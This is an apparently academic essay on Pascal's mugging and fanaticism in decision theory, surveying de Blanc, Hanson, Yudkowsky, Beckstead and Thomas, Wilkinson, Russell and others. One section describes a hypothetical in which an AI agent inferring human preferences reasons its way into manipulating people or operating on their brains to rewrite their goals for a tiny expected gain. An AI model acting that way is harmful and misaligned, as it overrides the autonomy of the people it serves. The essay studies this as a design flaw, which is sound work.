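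The theorem concerns an agent that sends numbers to an unknown environment and receives numbers back. It makes these assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far.
- A computer can calculate a floor for those probabilities, meaning a positive number for each program that is no higher than the probability the agent gives it.
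- The utility of the possible outputs has no limit, and its size is always at least that of some computable function that also has no limit.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of any input that the agent has not yet tried fails to converge.

The proof uses a sequence, B(j), that overtakes every computable function infinitely often. With all programs listed in order, B(j) is the largest output that any of the first j programs gives for the input in question, which makes the sequence similar to the Busy Beaver numbers. For each program that sets a new record, de Blanc constructs an environment that matches all the agent's observations and then delivers an outcome with a utility of at least B(j) in size. The probabilities of these environments have a computable lower bound, so the size of the utility exceeds one divided by the probability infinitely often, and each time the product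 of the two is at least 1 in size. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size cannot converge.

A harsher simplicity penalty would not help. If the agent used 2 to the power −2ⁿ instead of 2⁻ⁿ, a computer could still calculate the floor, and the same proof would apply. Under these assumptions, the sums for a computable utility function converge only if the utility is bounded.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If a program can find outcomes of ever higher utility, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If a program can also find outcomes of ever lower utility, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. No finite record of observations removes the problem. De Blanc calls bounding the utility function perhaps the simplest remedy. A designer could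 also have the agent consider fewer environments, use a utility function that no program can compute, or drop the assumption that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc found that assumption the most questionable philosophically, and compared it to supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families instead of the families themselves.

A contributor to the online discussion *tactics against antipascal mugging* considered an undefined sum worse than the mugging itself. Paying the mugger is an unpopular answer but a valid one, whereas an undefined sum gives the agent no basis for choosing. In practice, a machine would have to stop adding somewhere. If it stopped at programs of 1,000 bits, it would get a definite total, but nearly all of it would come from a handful of extreme hypotheses, and continuing to 1,010 bits could reverse its choice.

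### An error that nobody could detect

Even when the sum is finite, the agent's choice depends on a probability it cannot check. Suppose the mugger offers 10²⁰ happy days. If Pascal puts the chance of receiving them at 10⁻²⁰, he should give up as much as one happy day in exchange. If he puts it at 10⁻¹⁸, he should give up as many as 100. He cannot learn from experience which estimate is right. To reject the higher one at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, he would need records of about 3 × 10¹⁸ such offers, all of them broken. If eight billion people each received one offer a day, collecting those records would take about a million years.

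*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who warns Pascal about mistakes in estimating tiny probabilities. The offer he accepted was a good deal at a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ but would have been a bad one at 10⁻¹⁹. Such mistakes also tend to inflate the expected value he calculates. Suppose the right probability is 10⁻¹⁵, and Pascal is equally likely to arrive at 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻¹⁴. The average of the three is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is too high because a tenfold overestimate adds much more than a tenfold underestimate takes away. The friend therefore advises him to decide in advance to scale his estimates down.

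That advice would stop some muggings, but any correction of this kind is finite, so a large enough promise would still persuade Pascal to pay. It can also lead him to plan to refuse muggers who seem relatively honest and pay those who seem especially dishonest. In Russell's simplest model, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal can only guess at random which kind he has met. Whatever he guesses, the real chance averages about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger offers enough days to give Pascal a 50% expected profit if his guess is right. If he guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, which are really worth 0.75 of a day, so he should refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to offer 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which are really worth about 7,500, so he should pay.

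If he knew that his guesses were worthless, he could ignore them and keep to 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The muggers would then base their offers on that figure, and he would pay them all.

### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to doubt the mugger more as the number of lives increases. If one person's decision settles the fate of n people, only about one person in n can be in that position. Before looking at any evidence, each person should therefore assign a probability of about 1/n to being the one who decides. Multiplying 1/n by the n lives at stake gives about one life, however large n is. Yudkowsky called this reduction in probability a leverage penalty.

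His objection in *Pascal's Muggle* was that an agent with the penalty would reject good evidence. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googolplex lives and, when the agent refuses, tears open the sky to reveal the controls of the simulation. The agent would need more than a googol bits of evidence to overcome odds of one in a googolplex. A person's senses deliver perhaps a million bits a second, and the chance that the brain has malfunctioned and invented the scene is always greater than one in a googolplex. The agent would therefore remain certain that the mugger will not save those people.

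The same agent would reject some scientific theories that fit the evidence. Yudkowsky imagines a physicist who finds simple equations for dark energy that fit every telescope observation. The equations also imply that humanity's descendants could create a googolplex people if humanity survives the present. The agent has to reject the equations because they would give people alive today too much influence.

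Stakes on the scale of the visible universe do not cause this difficulty. If the future could contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and 10¹¹ humans are jointly responsible for it, Yudkowsky puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at around 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence would overcome that prior, and a person gets far more than that by looking around a room.

Yudkowsky also noticed that the agent might act sensibly even if its beliefs stayed absurd. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth. The agent's probability rises from 1/n to 10⁹/n, and multiplying by n lives gives an expected billion lives, so it pays the five dollars. The offer's value now depends on the strength of the evidence, not the size of the promise, so a manipulator would do better to fake evidence than to name a bigger number. If the agent treated a conjuring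 trick as billion-to-one evidence when it was only ten-to-one evidence, it would overvalue the offer by a factor of a hundred million.

Yudkowsky was uneasy about an agent that pays while remaining almost certain that paying does no good. If the agent saw the sky open, he would prefer it to conclude that its original probability had been a mistake. The mugger can then ask the agent to imagine the sky opening, and argue that if it would believe the offer in that case, it must already give the offer a probability well above 1/n. Yudkowsky replied that only real evidence should prompt the revision. He accepted that this is logically inconsistent, but defended it as reasonable for a mind with limited computing power. He offered no exact rule for when an AI should throw out its old probabilities, so a designer would still have to specify one.

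The leverage penalty must also be combined with the simplicity penalty. There are infinitely many possible values of n, and if each contributes 1/n × n = 1 life to the sum, the total is infinite. Yudkowsky expected the two penalties together to make the sum converge. De Blanc's theorem does not rule this out, because its proof requires a computable lower bound on the agent's probabilities, and dividing each probability by the number of people at stake removes that bound. Yudkowsky called the combination his best idea so far but described the problem as wide open.

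Hanson's argument also applies only when the stakes depend on the number of people affected. As *tactics against antipascal mugging* points out, a mugger could threaten to make one person suffer with an intensity of 3↑↑↑3. Only one person's fate is then at stake, so the argument gives no reason to think the agent's position is improbable.

### Promises that cancel out

Pascal's original wager recommends belief in God for the sake of an infinite reward. A common reply is that some other god might reward only atheists, and that the infinite rewards on either side cancel. Readers of Yudkowsky's first post made the same reply about the mugger, arguing that he might kill the people because the AI paid.

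When the stakes are finite, the possibility that paying will save lives and the possibility that it will kill the same number cancel only if they are equally likely. Suppose 10³⁰ lives are at stake, and the AI thinks there is a 10⁻²⁰ chance that paying will save them. If it thinks the chance that paying will kill them is lower by one part in a million, the probabilities differ by 10⁻²⁶, and paying saves a net expected 10⁻²⁶ × 10³⁰ = 10,000 lives. Yudkowsky argued that the offer itself would create some difference, because someone who means to kill people is not exactly as likely to promise to save them as someone who means to save them.

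One reader doubted that the usual link between what people say and what they do holds for a stranger who opens with an outrageous claim to make a profit. This might reverse the sign of the difference between the two probabilities, but it would not make the difference zero. If it did reverse the sign, the AI would have an overwhelming reason to refuse rather than to pay, and its decision would still depend on comparing two probabilities that nobody can measure.

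Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue that Pascal may discount the mugger's offer if there are many unspoken rewards, symmetric with the one on offer, for choosing otherwise. For example, someone who has said nothing might just as well give him a fantastic reward for keeping his wallet. This "many muggers" reply has the advantage of leaving ordinary expected-utility theory intact, but the required symmetry is hard to achieve. The mugger has spoken and the others have not, and if that is even slight evidence for the spoken offer, a large enough reward will magnify its effect on expected utility.

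### Refusing as a policy

*Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* (2017) argues against paying the mugger because paying attracts more muggers. It holds this view even though it puts the chance that the mugger is genuine far above five in a googolplex, which gives paying an excellent expected value. Robbers carry guns because people hand over money at gunpoint. If people also paid robbers who pointed bananas, robbers would point bananas. An agent should therefore consider what behavior its general way of making decisions encourages, and never pay for an unsupported claim.

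The author pays the stranger once the sky has opened. A liar who can open the sky has spent more than five dollars' worth of effort and could get money more easily in other ways, so paying would not encourage imitators.

This is persuasive as advice to people, but it does not settle the matter for an agent with unlimited stakes. One reader replied that the costs of attracting muggers all fall in the ordinary world, and that a tiny chance of saving a googolplex lives outweighs them. Even if paying attracted a trillion false muggers who took five trillion dollars in total, a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of saving a googolplex lives would be worth incomparably more. Another reader thought such an agent would keep paying every false mugger and, when its money ran out, do whatever it could to get more.

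The author answered that the policy also affects similar reasoners elsewhere, including the inhabitants of the worlds the mugger offers to save. Another answer was that, before anyone has made an offer, the probability of a genuine offer without evidence is small enough to ignore. This second answer relies again on a very small prior probability, which the policy was supposed to make unnecessary.

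### Probabilities that fall as the promise grows

Pascal could refuse to name a probability until he hears the promise, and then choose a lower one for a bigger promise. Yudkowsky considered something similar in his first post, a penalty on hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory. That penalty would stop the mugger, but it would also favour the view that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computation than real galaxies.

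Hiller and Hasan test a simpler rule in a dialogue of their own. Their Pascal gives a promise of x days of bliss the probability

1 ÷ [10⁶ × (x + 1,000)]

For any x, the expected reward is then less than a millionth of a day, so Pascal keeps his wallet. The mugger responds that he has a boss who, whenever the mugger promises x days, will have 2ˣ colleagues silently promise the same. Pascal finds this ridiculous and gives it a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. But for a promise of 100 days there would be about 10³⁰ colleagues, and by Pascal's own formula the offer is worth more than 100,000 days even after he accounts for that probability.

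Pascal replaces x with 2ˣ in the formula, which makes the offer worthless again. The mugger objects that Pascal is inventing probabilities to justify a decision he has already made, and hints at further powers that would require another new formula. Pascal admits that he has no independent idea of what the formula should be.

He could avoid the rewriting by dividing the probability of every hypothesis by whatever is at stake in it, but Hanson's argument justifies that rule only when the stakes are numbers of people. The rule would also bring back the problem of the agent who cannot believe the hole in the sky. The remaining options are to change the utility function or the decision rule, for example by bounding utility or ignoring probabilities below a threshold.

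### A mugging without a mugger

An AI can meet the same problem while trying to learn what people want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an agent that infers a person's reward function, the measure of what the person wants, from their behaviour. In an appendix, the agent can act on what it has inferred by either leaving the person alone or using manipulation, drugs or brain surgery to make them perfectly pursue, from then on, a reward function Q of the agent's choosing.

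The agent is nearly sure that the person has an ordinary reward function, R. But it gives a small probability, ε, to a strange alternative, under which the person's true preferences are R if the agent leaves them alone and Q if it overrides them. If the person is already fully rational, the two actions have these expected values:

Leave the person alone: V*(R)

Override the person: ε × V*(Q) + (1 − ε) × V(R given Q)

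V*(R) is the most that a person could achieve by the standard of R, and V*(Q) is the most by the standard of Q. V(R given Q) is how well the overridden person's life goes by the standard of R. The first line does not depend on ε, because the two hypotheses agree about a person the agent has left alone.

The agent chooses Q. If it chooses Q = R, overriding the person is worth the same as doing nothing, so the best override is never worse than doing nothing. It is better if Q is easy to satisfy and satisfying it does little harm by the standard of R. For example, suppose the highest possible score is 1 and the person's life scores 0.6 by R. The agent could pick a Q that gives a score of 1 to the behaviour R already recommends. Overriding the person is then worth ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × 0.6 = 0.6 + 0.4ε. If ε is one in a million, the agent operates on the person's brain for a gain of 4 × 10⁻⁷.

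Bostrom's mugger needed a prize of 10¹⁸ days, but here every reward lies between −1 and 1. The tiny probability still determines what the agent does because no opposing consideration offsets it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that R does not depend on the override itself, so the calculation leaves out a person's wish to be left alone. They also assume that the override always works and that the agent maximises expected reward over the hypotheses it considers.

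If R does count the override as a loss, the agent's decision depends on the size of ε. Suppose the loss is one millionth of a point. When ε is 10⁻⁶, the gain of 4 × 10⁻⁷ is smaller than the loss, so the agent leaves the person alone. When ε is 10⁻⁵, the gain is 4 × 10⁻⁶ and the agent operates. A tenfold drift in its estimate of ε is enough to change its decision. If rewards had no upper limit, the agent could choose a Q that awarded any amount, and no fixed loss would protect the person.

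Watching people the agent has left alone will not correct the estimate either, because the strange hypothesis and the ordinary one make the same predictions about them. In the main part of the paper, Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable account of how the person plans, and that a preference for simple explanations does not pick out the reasonable one. They conclude that designers have to build in assumptions about human preferences that the agent cannot learn from observation.

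Real people are not fully rational, so the agent can gain by overriding them even without the strange hypothesis (ε = 0). Suppose a person's mistakes reduce their score from 0.6 to 0.5. If the agent overrides them with Q = R, they pursue their own goals perfectly and the agent gains 0.1. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. In this example, a person would be safe from the agent only if they valued being left alone at more than 0.1.

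## A chain of trades toward ever longer odds, and the argument over fanaticism

In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal gives up his wallet for one extravagant promise. A person can reach equally long odds through many small steps that each look like an excellent trade. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses such a series to show that every theory of how good risky options are must accept either fanaticism or one of two other unwelcome consequences.

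### Fifty thousand trades

In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. The person accepts, and the devil offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999². Each new ticket multiplies the years by ten and keeps 99.9% of the probability. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and the probability that it works is

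0.999^50,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻²²

or about 2 chances in 10²². The person almost certainly dies that night.

Each trade offers a life ten times as long but gives up a thousandth of the remaining probability of getting it. This multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so an agent that maximises expected years accepts every trade. The probability is still about one half after 693 trades, but falls to about 1% after 4,603. It is hard to say which trade was the mistake, because each one gives up so little probability for a much longer life.

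The general argument does not depend on these numbers. Timidity is the view that at some point no increase in the prize makes up for even a slight loss of probability. If timidity is false, a large enough prize can always make up for a slight loss. We can then start with a sure payoff and build a chain of options, each slightly less likely to pay off than the one before but better because its prize is large enough to compensate. A finite number of steps brings the probability down to any level above zero. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then the final long shot is better than the sure payoff. This holds however good the sure payoff is and however small the final probability, which is the view called fanaticism, or recklessness in Beckstead and Thomas's terms. A theory must therefore imply fanaticism, imply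 timidity or violate transitivity.

Someone who gives up transitivity can approve of every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But that person would also pay to swap the last ticket for the first, and could then start the series again. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this option aside, although they think it reasonable to take it more seriously after seeing the drawbacks of the other two.

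The devil can still lead an agent with ordinary caution about risk to accept ever longer odds. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of zeros in the number of years, so that 10 years is worth 1 unit and 1,000 years is worth 3. After n trades its expected utility is n × 0.999ⁿ, which stops rising at the thousandth trade, when the ticket still has a 37% chance of working, so the agent refuses to go further. But if the devil starts again with prizes that double the number of zeros each time, the agent will keep trading however low the odds get. Only a ceiling on utility prevents this for any series of prizes. Risk-weighted expected utility theory, developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, has the same problem. It gives extra weight to an option's worse outcomes, which shrinks the value of a long shot, but a big enough prize can outweigh this.

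A different series of changes is a problem for timid theories. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid theory implies that no number of lives at 9.9% would be better. The raffle is then changed so that it saves 10,000 lives in 99 of every 100 wins and 999 lives in the remaining one. A second change makes these numbers 100,000 and 998. Each change multiplies the lives saved in the 99 wins by ten and saves one fewer life in the remaining win. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. The timid theory therefore implies that at least one of these changes was not an improvement.

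### Bednets or positronium

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* makes the fullest case for accepting fanaticism. It begins with a choice called Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One would spend it on bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other would study how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that should be common in the far future. The donation to research would have a tiny chance, say one in 10¹⁰⁰, of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value theory favours the research. Fanaticism would also favour a gamble at such odds if the prize were finite but large enough.

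Most people find this verdict absurd. Wilkinson answers that intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. In another, many people rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than a safe one. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* grants that people have such biases but still treats fanaticism as an apparent counterexample to expected value theory, and defends a "moderate" theory that rejects fanaticism.

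A common argument for maximising expected value is that it gives the best results in the long run. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once, and too briefly to benefit from long-run averages. Wilkinson replies that many agents contribute to how well the whole world goes, so results can average out across all their choices. This helps at modest odds, but odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰ would require an enormous number of agents. If ten billion people had each made one such choice every second since the Big Bang, they would have made fewer than 10²⁸ choices, and almost certainly none would have succeeded. The reply therefore requires something close to infinitely many decision-makers, and Wilkinson considers it plausible that the universe contains infinitely many.

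Wilkinson's arguments for fanaticism do not assume expected value theory. One rests on a principle he calls Minimal Tradeoffs: there is some fixed fraction below 1 such that multiplying the probability of success by it is always worthwhile if the prize grows enough. In the devil's trades, the fraction is 0.999. Together with transitivity, the principle implies fanaticism by the argument already given. Wilkinson concedes that opponents can deny the principle, and that doing so may seem to mean giving up little.

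A more demanding argument uses a principle called Scale Independence, or Scale Consistency in another version of the paper. If one option is at least as good as another, it should remain so when every outcome in both becomes k times as valuable. Suppose fanaticism is false, so that for some tiny probability ε and some sure value v, no prize with probability ε is better than v. There are two possibilities:

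- A large enough prize at ε is better than some smaller sure value v′. Multiply both options by a number that raises v′ to v or above. The prize is now larger still, but it is no longer better than the sure value, so Scale Independence fails.
- No prize at ε is better than any positive sure value, however small. Somewhere between ε and 1 there must then be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than any benefit at the higher one. At that point, an astronomical number of lives is no better than a trivial benefit that is very slightly more likely.

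Someone who bounds utility will accept that Scale Independence fails. For example, suppose each life adds one unit of utility until the total reaches a ceiling at 10¹² lives. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 10⁹ lives is then worth 1,000 units, which is more than saving one life for sure. If both options become 10¹² times as large, both outcomes reach the ceiling, so the sure option is worth 10¹² units, the long shot is worth only a million, and the ranking reverses. Wilkinson thinks the size of the stakes should not affect the ranking in this way. On the theory of value he assumes, only ratios between differences in value are meaningful, and multiplying everything by k preserves those ratios. An opponent could reply that lives come in natural units, so one life and 10¹² lives differ in more than scale. Wilkinson recognises that a richer theory of value could allow this, but sees no independent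 reason to adopt one.

### Lives in a distant galaxy

Beckstead and Thomas also argue that a timid agent's choices depend on things it cannot affect. Take an agent whose utility rises by one unit for each happy life in the world, up to 10¹² lives. A distant galaxy contains either 10¹² lives or none, depending on a coin toss the agent has not seen. The agent can fund one of two projects nearby.

| What happens | Probability | Lives in the distant galaxy | Large project adds | Small project adds |
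|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 10¹² | 10²⁴ | 0 |
| Tails, and a rare draw succeeds | 10⁻¹³ | 0 | 0 | 10¹² |
| Tails, and the draw fails | about 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The large project would create a trillion times as many lives as the small one, and its chance of success is five trillion times higher. But it succeeds only when the distant galaxy already contains enough value to reach the agent's ceiling, so the agent gives it no value. The small project is worth 10⁻¹³ × 10¹² = 0.1 units, so the agent chooses it. An agent following any timid theory will fail to prefer the large project in some case like this, if distant lives count as much as nearby ones.

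Population ethicists have long raised a similar objection to the view that the average quality of life determines how good the world is. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Timid theories can also depend on such facts, even if they don't use averages. Wilkinson regards this dependence as more absurd than fanaticism.

The argument seems to rest on Separability, the principle that adding the same background to two options never changes which is better. The large project is clearly better on its own, so it should still be better whatever happens in the other galaxy. *On two arguments for fanaticism* (Russell, 2023) showed that this principle cannot be true in general if all that matters is the number of happy lives.

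### What the St Petersburg gamble does to dominance

Russell's proof needs one other principle, stochastic dominance. On this principle, one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Even critics of expected value theory usually accept it, since anyone who denies it must accept either that replacing an outcome with a better one may not improve an option, or that something besides outcomes and their probabilities matters.

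The proof adapts the St Petersburg gamble, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The lottery W creates 2 lives if the coin lands heads on the first toss, 4 if it first does so on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Two other lotteries, X and Y, also depend on one bonus toss.

| Bonus toss, and first heads in the main series | Probability | W | X | Y | W + W | X + Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
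| Heads, toss 1 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heads, toss 2 | 1/8 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Heads, toss 3 | 1/16 | 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Tails, toss 1 | 1/4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tails, toss 2 | 1/8 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Tails, toss 3 | 1/16 | 8 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

By itself, X has a 1/2 chance of creating 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3 and a 1/8 chance of 7. Each number is one less than W gives with the same probability, so W dominates X. Y has the same probabilities as X, so W dominates Y too. If one copy of W is nearby and another is in a distant galaxy, then by Separability, replacing the nearby copy with X makes things worse, and replacing the distant one with Y makes them worse again. But X and Y together create exactly as many lives as the two copies of W, however the coins land, so the combination would have to be worse than itself.

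A defender of the galaxy argument can retreat to a weaker principle that applies only to options with finitely many possible outcomes. This principle is consistent with stochastic dominance, and it still yields fanaticism if enough value in one place can always make up for a loss in another. Russell doubts that anyone has a good reason to believe this weaker principle. Separability was attractive because distant, unaffected events seemed irrelevant, and that reason applies equally to lotteries with infinitely many outcomes.

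Russell also describes a way to keep Separability and reject fanaticism. Nearby value and distant value each have their own ceiling, and total utility is the sum of the two. In the earlier table, such an agent would choose the large project, because a full galaxy elsewhere leaves plenty of room under the nearby ceiling. The drawback is that location now matters. Once the distant galaxy is nearly full, no improvement there can make up for a serious loss here, even if the same extra lives would easily make up for it if they were nearby.

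The St Petersburg gamble causes trouble for fanaticism even without Separability. Beckstead and Thomas start with any payoff x₀. If fanaticism is true, some payoff x₁ is so good that a 1/2 chance of it is better than x₀ for sure, some x₂ is so good that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x₁ for sure, and so on. They then combine these payoffs into one gamble with a 1/2 chance of x₁, a 1/4 chance of x₂, a 1/8 chance of x₃ and so on without end. This gamble is better than every payoff it could yield. Another appealing principle holds that if A is better than every possible outcome of B, then A is better than B. Fanaticism violates this principle, because the principle would make the gamble better than itself. Every fanatical theory that keeps transitivity and ordinary dominance has this problem, whether or not it uses expected values.

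### Trading one ticket for another

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, give the example of Lin, who values money in exact proportion to its amount and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble that pays in dollars. A version of the gamble that stops after n tosses is worth n dollars, so the full ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum. But the ticket always pays a finite sum, so it is worth less than anything better than every finite sum. It therefore has no fair price, finite or infinite.

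Lin holds a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble. Someone offers her $100 and a ticket for a separate St Petersburg gamble in exchange for it. The round trip to make the trade costs $50, but she goes, and learns on arrival that the other ticket has paid $16. The offer is now worth $116, which she values less than her own ticket, whose result is still unknown, so she goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused the trade whatever the other ticket had paid, and she could have foreseen this. Staying at home would certainly have left her better off.

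Lin can lose money even if she plans ahead. Suppose the other person is coming to her instead, and will tell her what her own ticket has paid before offering a trade in which Lin must add $100. Lin knows she will want to trade whatever she hears. Before she hears the result, the trade looks like a bad deal, so she would pay $50 to avoid the meeting. She would have done better to attend and refuse the trade. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, lists vulnerability to "money pumps", series of trades that lead to a sure loss, among the objections to fanaticism.

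Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which says that if B is at least as good as A given every possible answer to some question, and better given at least one, then B is better overall. They argue that the usual reasons for accepting the principle when the question has finitely many answers, such as avoiding foreseeable losses and never paying to avoid information, apply equally when it has infinitely many. Critics of those reasons can reject both versions of the principle, but it is hard to accept the finite version and reject the infinite one.

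They propose a remedy slightly weaker than a ceiling on utility. Preferences must not allow an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the last when measured from the same baseline. This rules out fanaticism about finite prizes, but it allows one outcome to be infinitely better than another. For example, Maggie finds a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park. Her preferences meet the requirement because there are only three possible outcomes, the aquarium, the park and staying at home. She would still give up a certain trip to the park for a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of the aquarium, so preferences that avoid the St Petersburg problem can still favour long shots.

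### Uncertainty about the Indus Valley

Wilkinson has another argument, which he considers stronger than the one about distant galaxies. It concerns the ancient Indus Valley, about which historians know less than they do about Egypt. Let B be the uncertain value of what happened there, and suppose it is independent of the choice at hand. The safe option adds v for sure, and the risky option adds an enormous prize with probability ε. For any level of total value u that the prize is sure to reach, compare how likely each option is to bring the world to that level. The risky option is ahead by

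ε × P(B is below u) − P(B is between u − v and u)

The first term is the chance that the background falls short of u and the prize makes up the difference. The second is the chance that it falls short by no more than v, so that the sure gain makes up the difference. If B is spread out widely enough, the second term is smaller for every u, so the risky option stochastically dominates the safe one.

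Someone who rejects fanaticism but accepts stochastic dominance must therefore prefer the risky option in this case. Yet if they studied the Indus Valley long enough to learn the exact value of B, they would no longer consider the risky option better, whatever that value was. (This assumes that adding a known amount of background value never changes a ranking.) They know this before they start studying, so it seems they should already give up the preference.

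That last step relies on Negative Reflection, the principle that if A is not better than B given any possible answer to a question, then A is not better than B now. Lin's trade violates this principle too. Before the other ticket's result is known, that ticket plus $100 stochastically dominates her own, but once the result is known, it is not better, whatever the result is. Russell had already reported in an earlier version of his paper, *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), that the general reflection principle is inconsistent with fanaticism, just as Separability is. A restricted version of each principle still supports fanaticism, but Russell found neither argument persuasive.

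In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends his own restricted principle, that adding a background must leave the ranking of two options unchanged if the background is probabilistically independent of both. This restriction blocks Russell's proof, in which the lotteries share the same coin tosses, and also the galaxy argument, in which one coin determines both the distant population and the large project's success. But what happened in the Indus Valley is independent of present choices, so the risky option must be better with or without it, and fanaticism follows.

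The restricted principle yields nearly all the verdicts of expected value theory, because for almost any two options with different expected values, some independent background would make the one with the higher expected value stochastically dominate the other. For example, it requires preferring a 51% chance of saving two lives to saving one for certain. Anyone who thinks modest caution about ordinary risks is reasonable has a strong motive to reject the principle.

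Wilkinson considers several reasons for accepting independence but not full Separability. One is that a correlated background seems to matter, because it can double a bet or hedge it. He rejects this defence because his principle leaves almost no room for caring about risk. The Countable Sure Thing Principle would also support independence, but it contradicts fanaticism. He finds a weaker sure-thing principle more promising. Once the agent knows the value of an independent background, it faces the original two options with the same amount added to every outcome. If it would rank them the same way whatever that value was, it should rank them that way without knowing the value. This is easier to accept than the same rule applied to any two options. He also argues that people should keep as much of the original intuition as consistency allows. That is fair, but Russell's separate ceilings keep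 Separability in full and lead away from fanaticism, although they let location matter.

### Living below a ceiling

The standard way to avoid fanaticism is bounded utility, which gives every outcome a value below a fixed ceiling. This removes the St Petersburg problem because no series of prizes can keep doubling in utility. For example, an agent whose utility rises by one unit per life up to 10¹² lives might have to choose between saving 1,000 lives for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10¹¹.

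If the agent thinks the rest of the world contains 10¹¹ lives, it is far below its ceiling. The long shot is worth 10⁻⁶ × 10¹¹ = 100,000 units, so the agent takes it, though it will almost certainly save nobody. If the agent thinks the world is only a million lives short of the ceiling, at most a million of the extra lives count, so the long shot is worth 1 unit and the agent saves the 1,000 instead.

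The choice changes when the rest of the world contains 999 billion lives, which leaves room for exactly 10⁹ more. An agent that estimates 998 billion values the long shot at 2,000 units and takes it. If it raises its estimate by only 0.15%, to 999.5 billion, the value falls to 500 units and it refuses. That revision may concern galaxies that nobody can visit. The ceiling does limit how far the devil can lead this agent, because even in an otherwise empty world, no prize at odds worse than one in a billion is worth 1,000 certain lives.

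More value elsewhere does not make every agent with bounded utility more cautious. Suppose the utility of n lives is n ÷ (n + 10¹²), which approaches but never reaches 1. With nobody elsewhere, the agent would give up 1,000 certain lives for a large enough prize at odds better than about one in a billion. With 10¹⁵ lives elsewhere, it would accept odds of one in a trillion, because the extra lives reduce the utility of the 1,000 by a larger factor than they reduce the most utility the prize could add. With the utility function 1 − e^(−n/10¹²), a known number of lives elsewhere doesn't affect the choice, since it shrinks every gain by the same factor. However, that function has no lower bound, so if suffering can push n below zero, the agent becomes fanatical about preventing tiny chances of enormous suffering.

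Adding a lower bound on utility is harder to defend than setting an upper one. It implies that, after enough suffering, further years of it would barely make things worse, which Beckstead and Thomas find especially implausible.

They also describe a case in which a bounded agent acts on an unlikely possibility because things have probably gone well. The people of Utopia have good records of a happy past, but cannot rule out that an earlier generation forged them to hide a terrible one. One policy would help all ten billion people alive if the records are true. Another would help only 100 people, and only if the records are false. Suppose that helping someone counts for 10⁻¹⁵ as much in the happy history, where the world's value is already close to its upper bound, as in the terrible one. If the chance of a forgery is one in a million, the first policy is worth about 10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 10⁻⁵ units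 and the second is worth 100 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁴. The agent therefore chooses the second policy, even though it will almost certainly help no one.

A bounded agent near the ceiling can also become very cautious at ordinary odds. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a coin toss gives either a very long happy life or an hour of misery. An agent for which 10¹⁰ happy years are already close to the ceiling would refuse to raise that prize to 10⁸⁰ years if this added one second to the misery.

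An agent may also doubt that utility has a ceiling. Suppose it has some confidence in each of several theories of value, each with its own utility function, and applies expected utility theory to its uncertainty about them. If it also follows the theories whenever they agree, and gives each some influence when the others are neutral, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that its overall utility is a weighted sum of theirs. The sum has no ceiling if any function in it has none, so any confidence in an unbounded theory would make the agent fanatical. The agent could avoid this by following only the theory it finds most likely, but it would then ignore every other theory, even one it considered almost as likely.

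### Stochastic dominance as the whole theory

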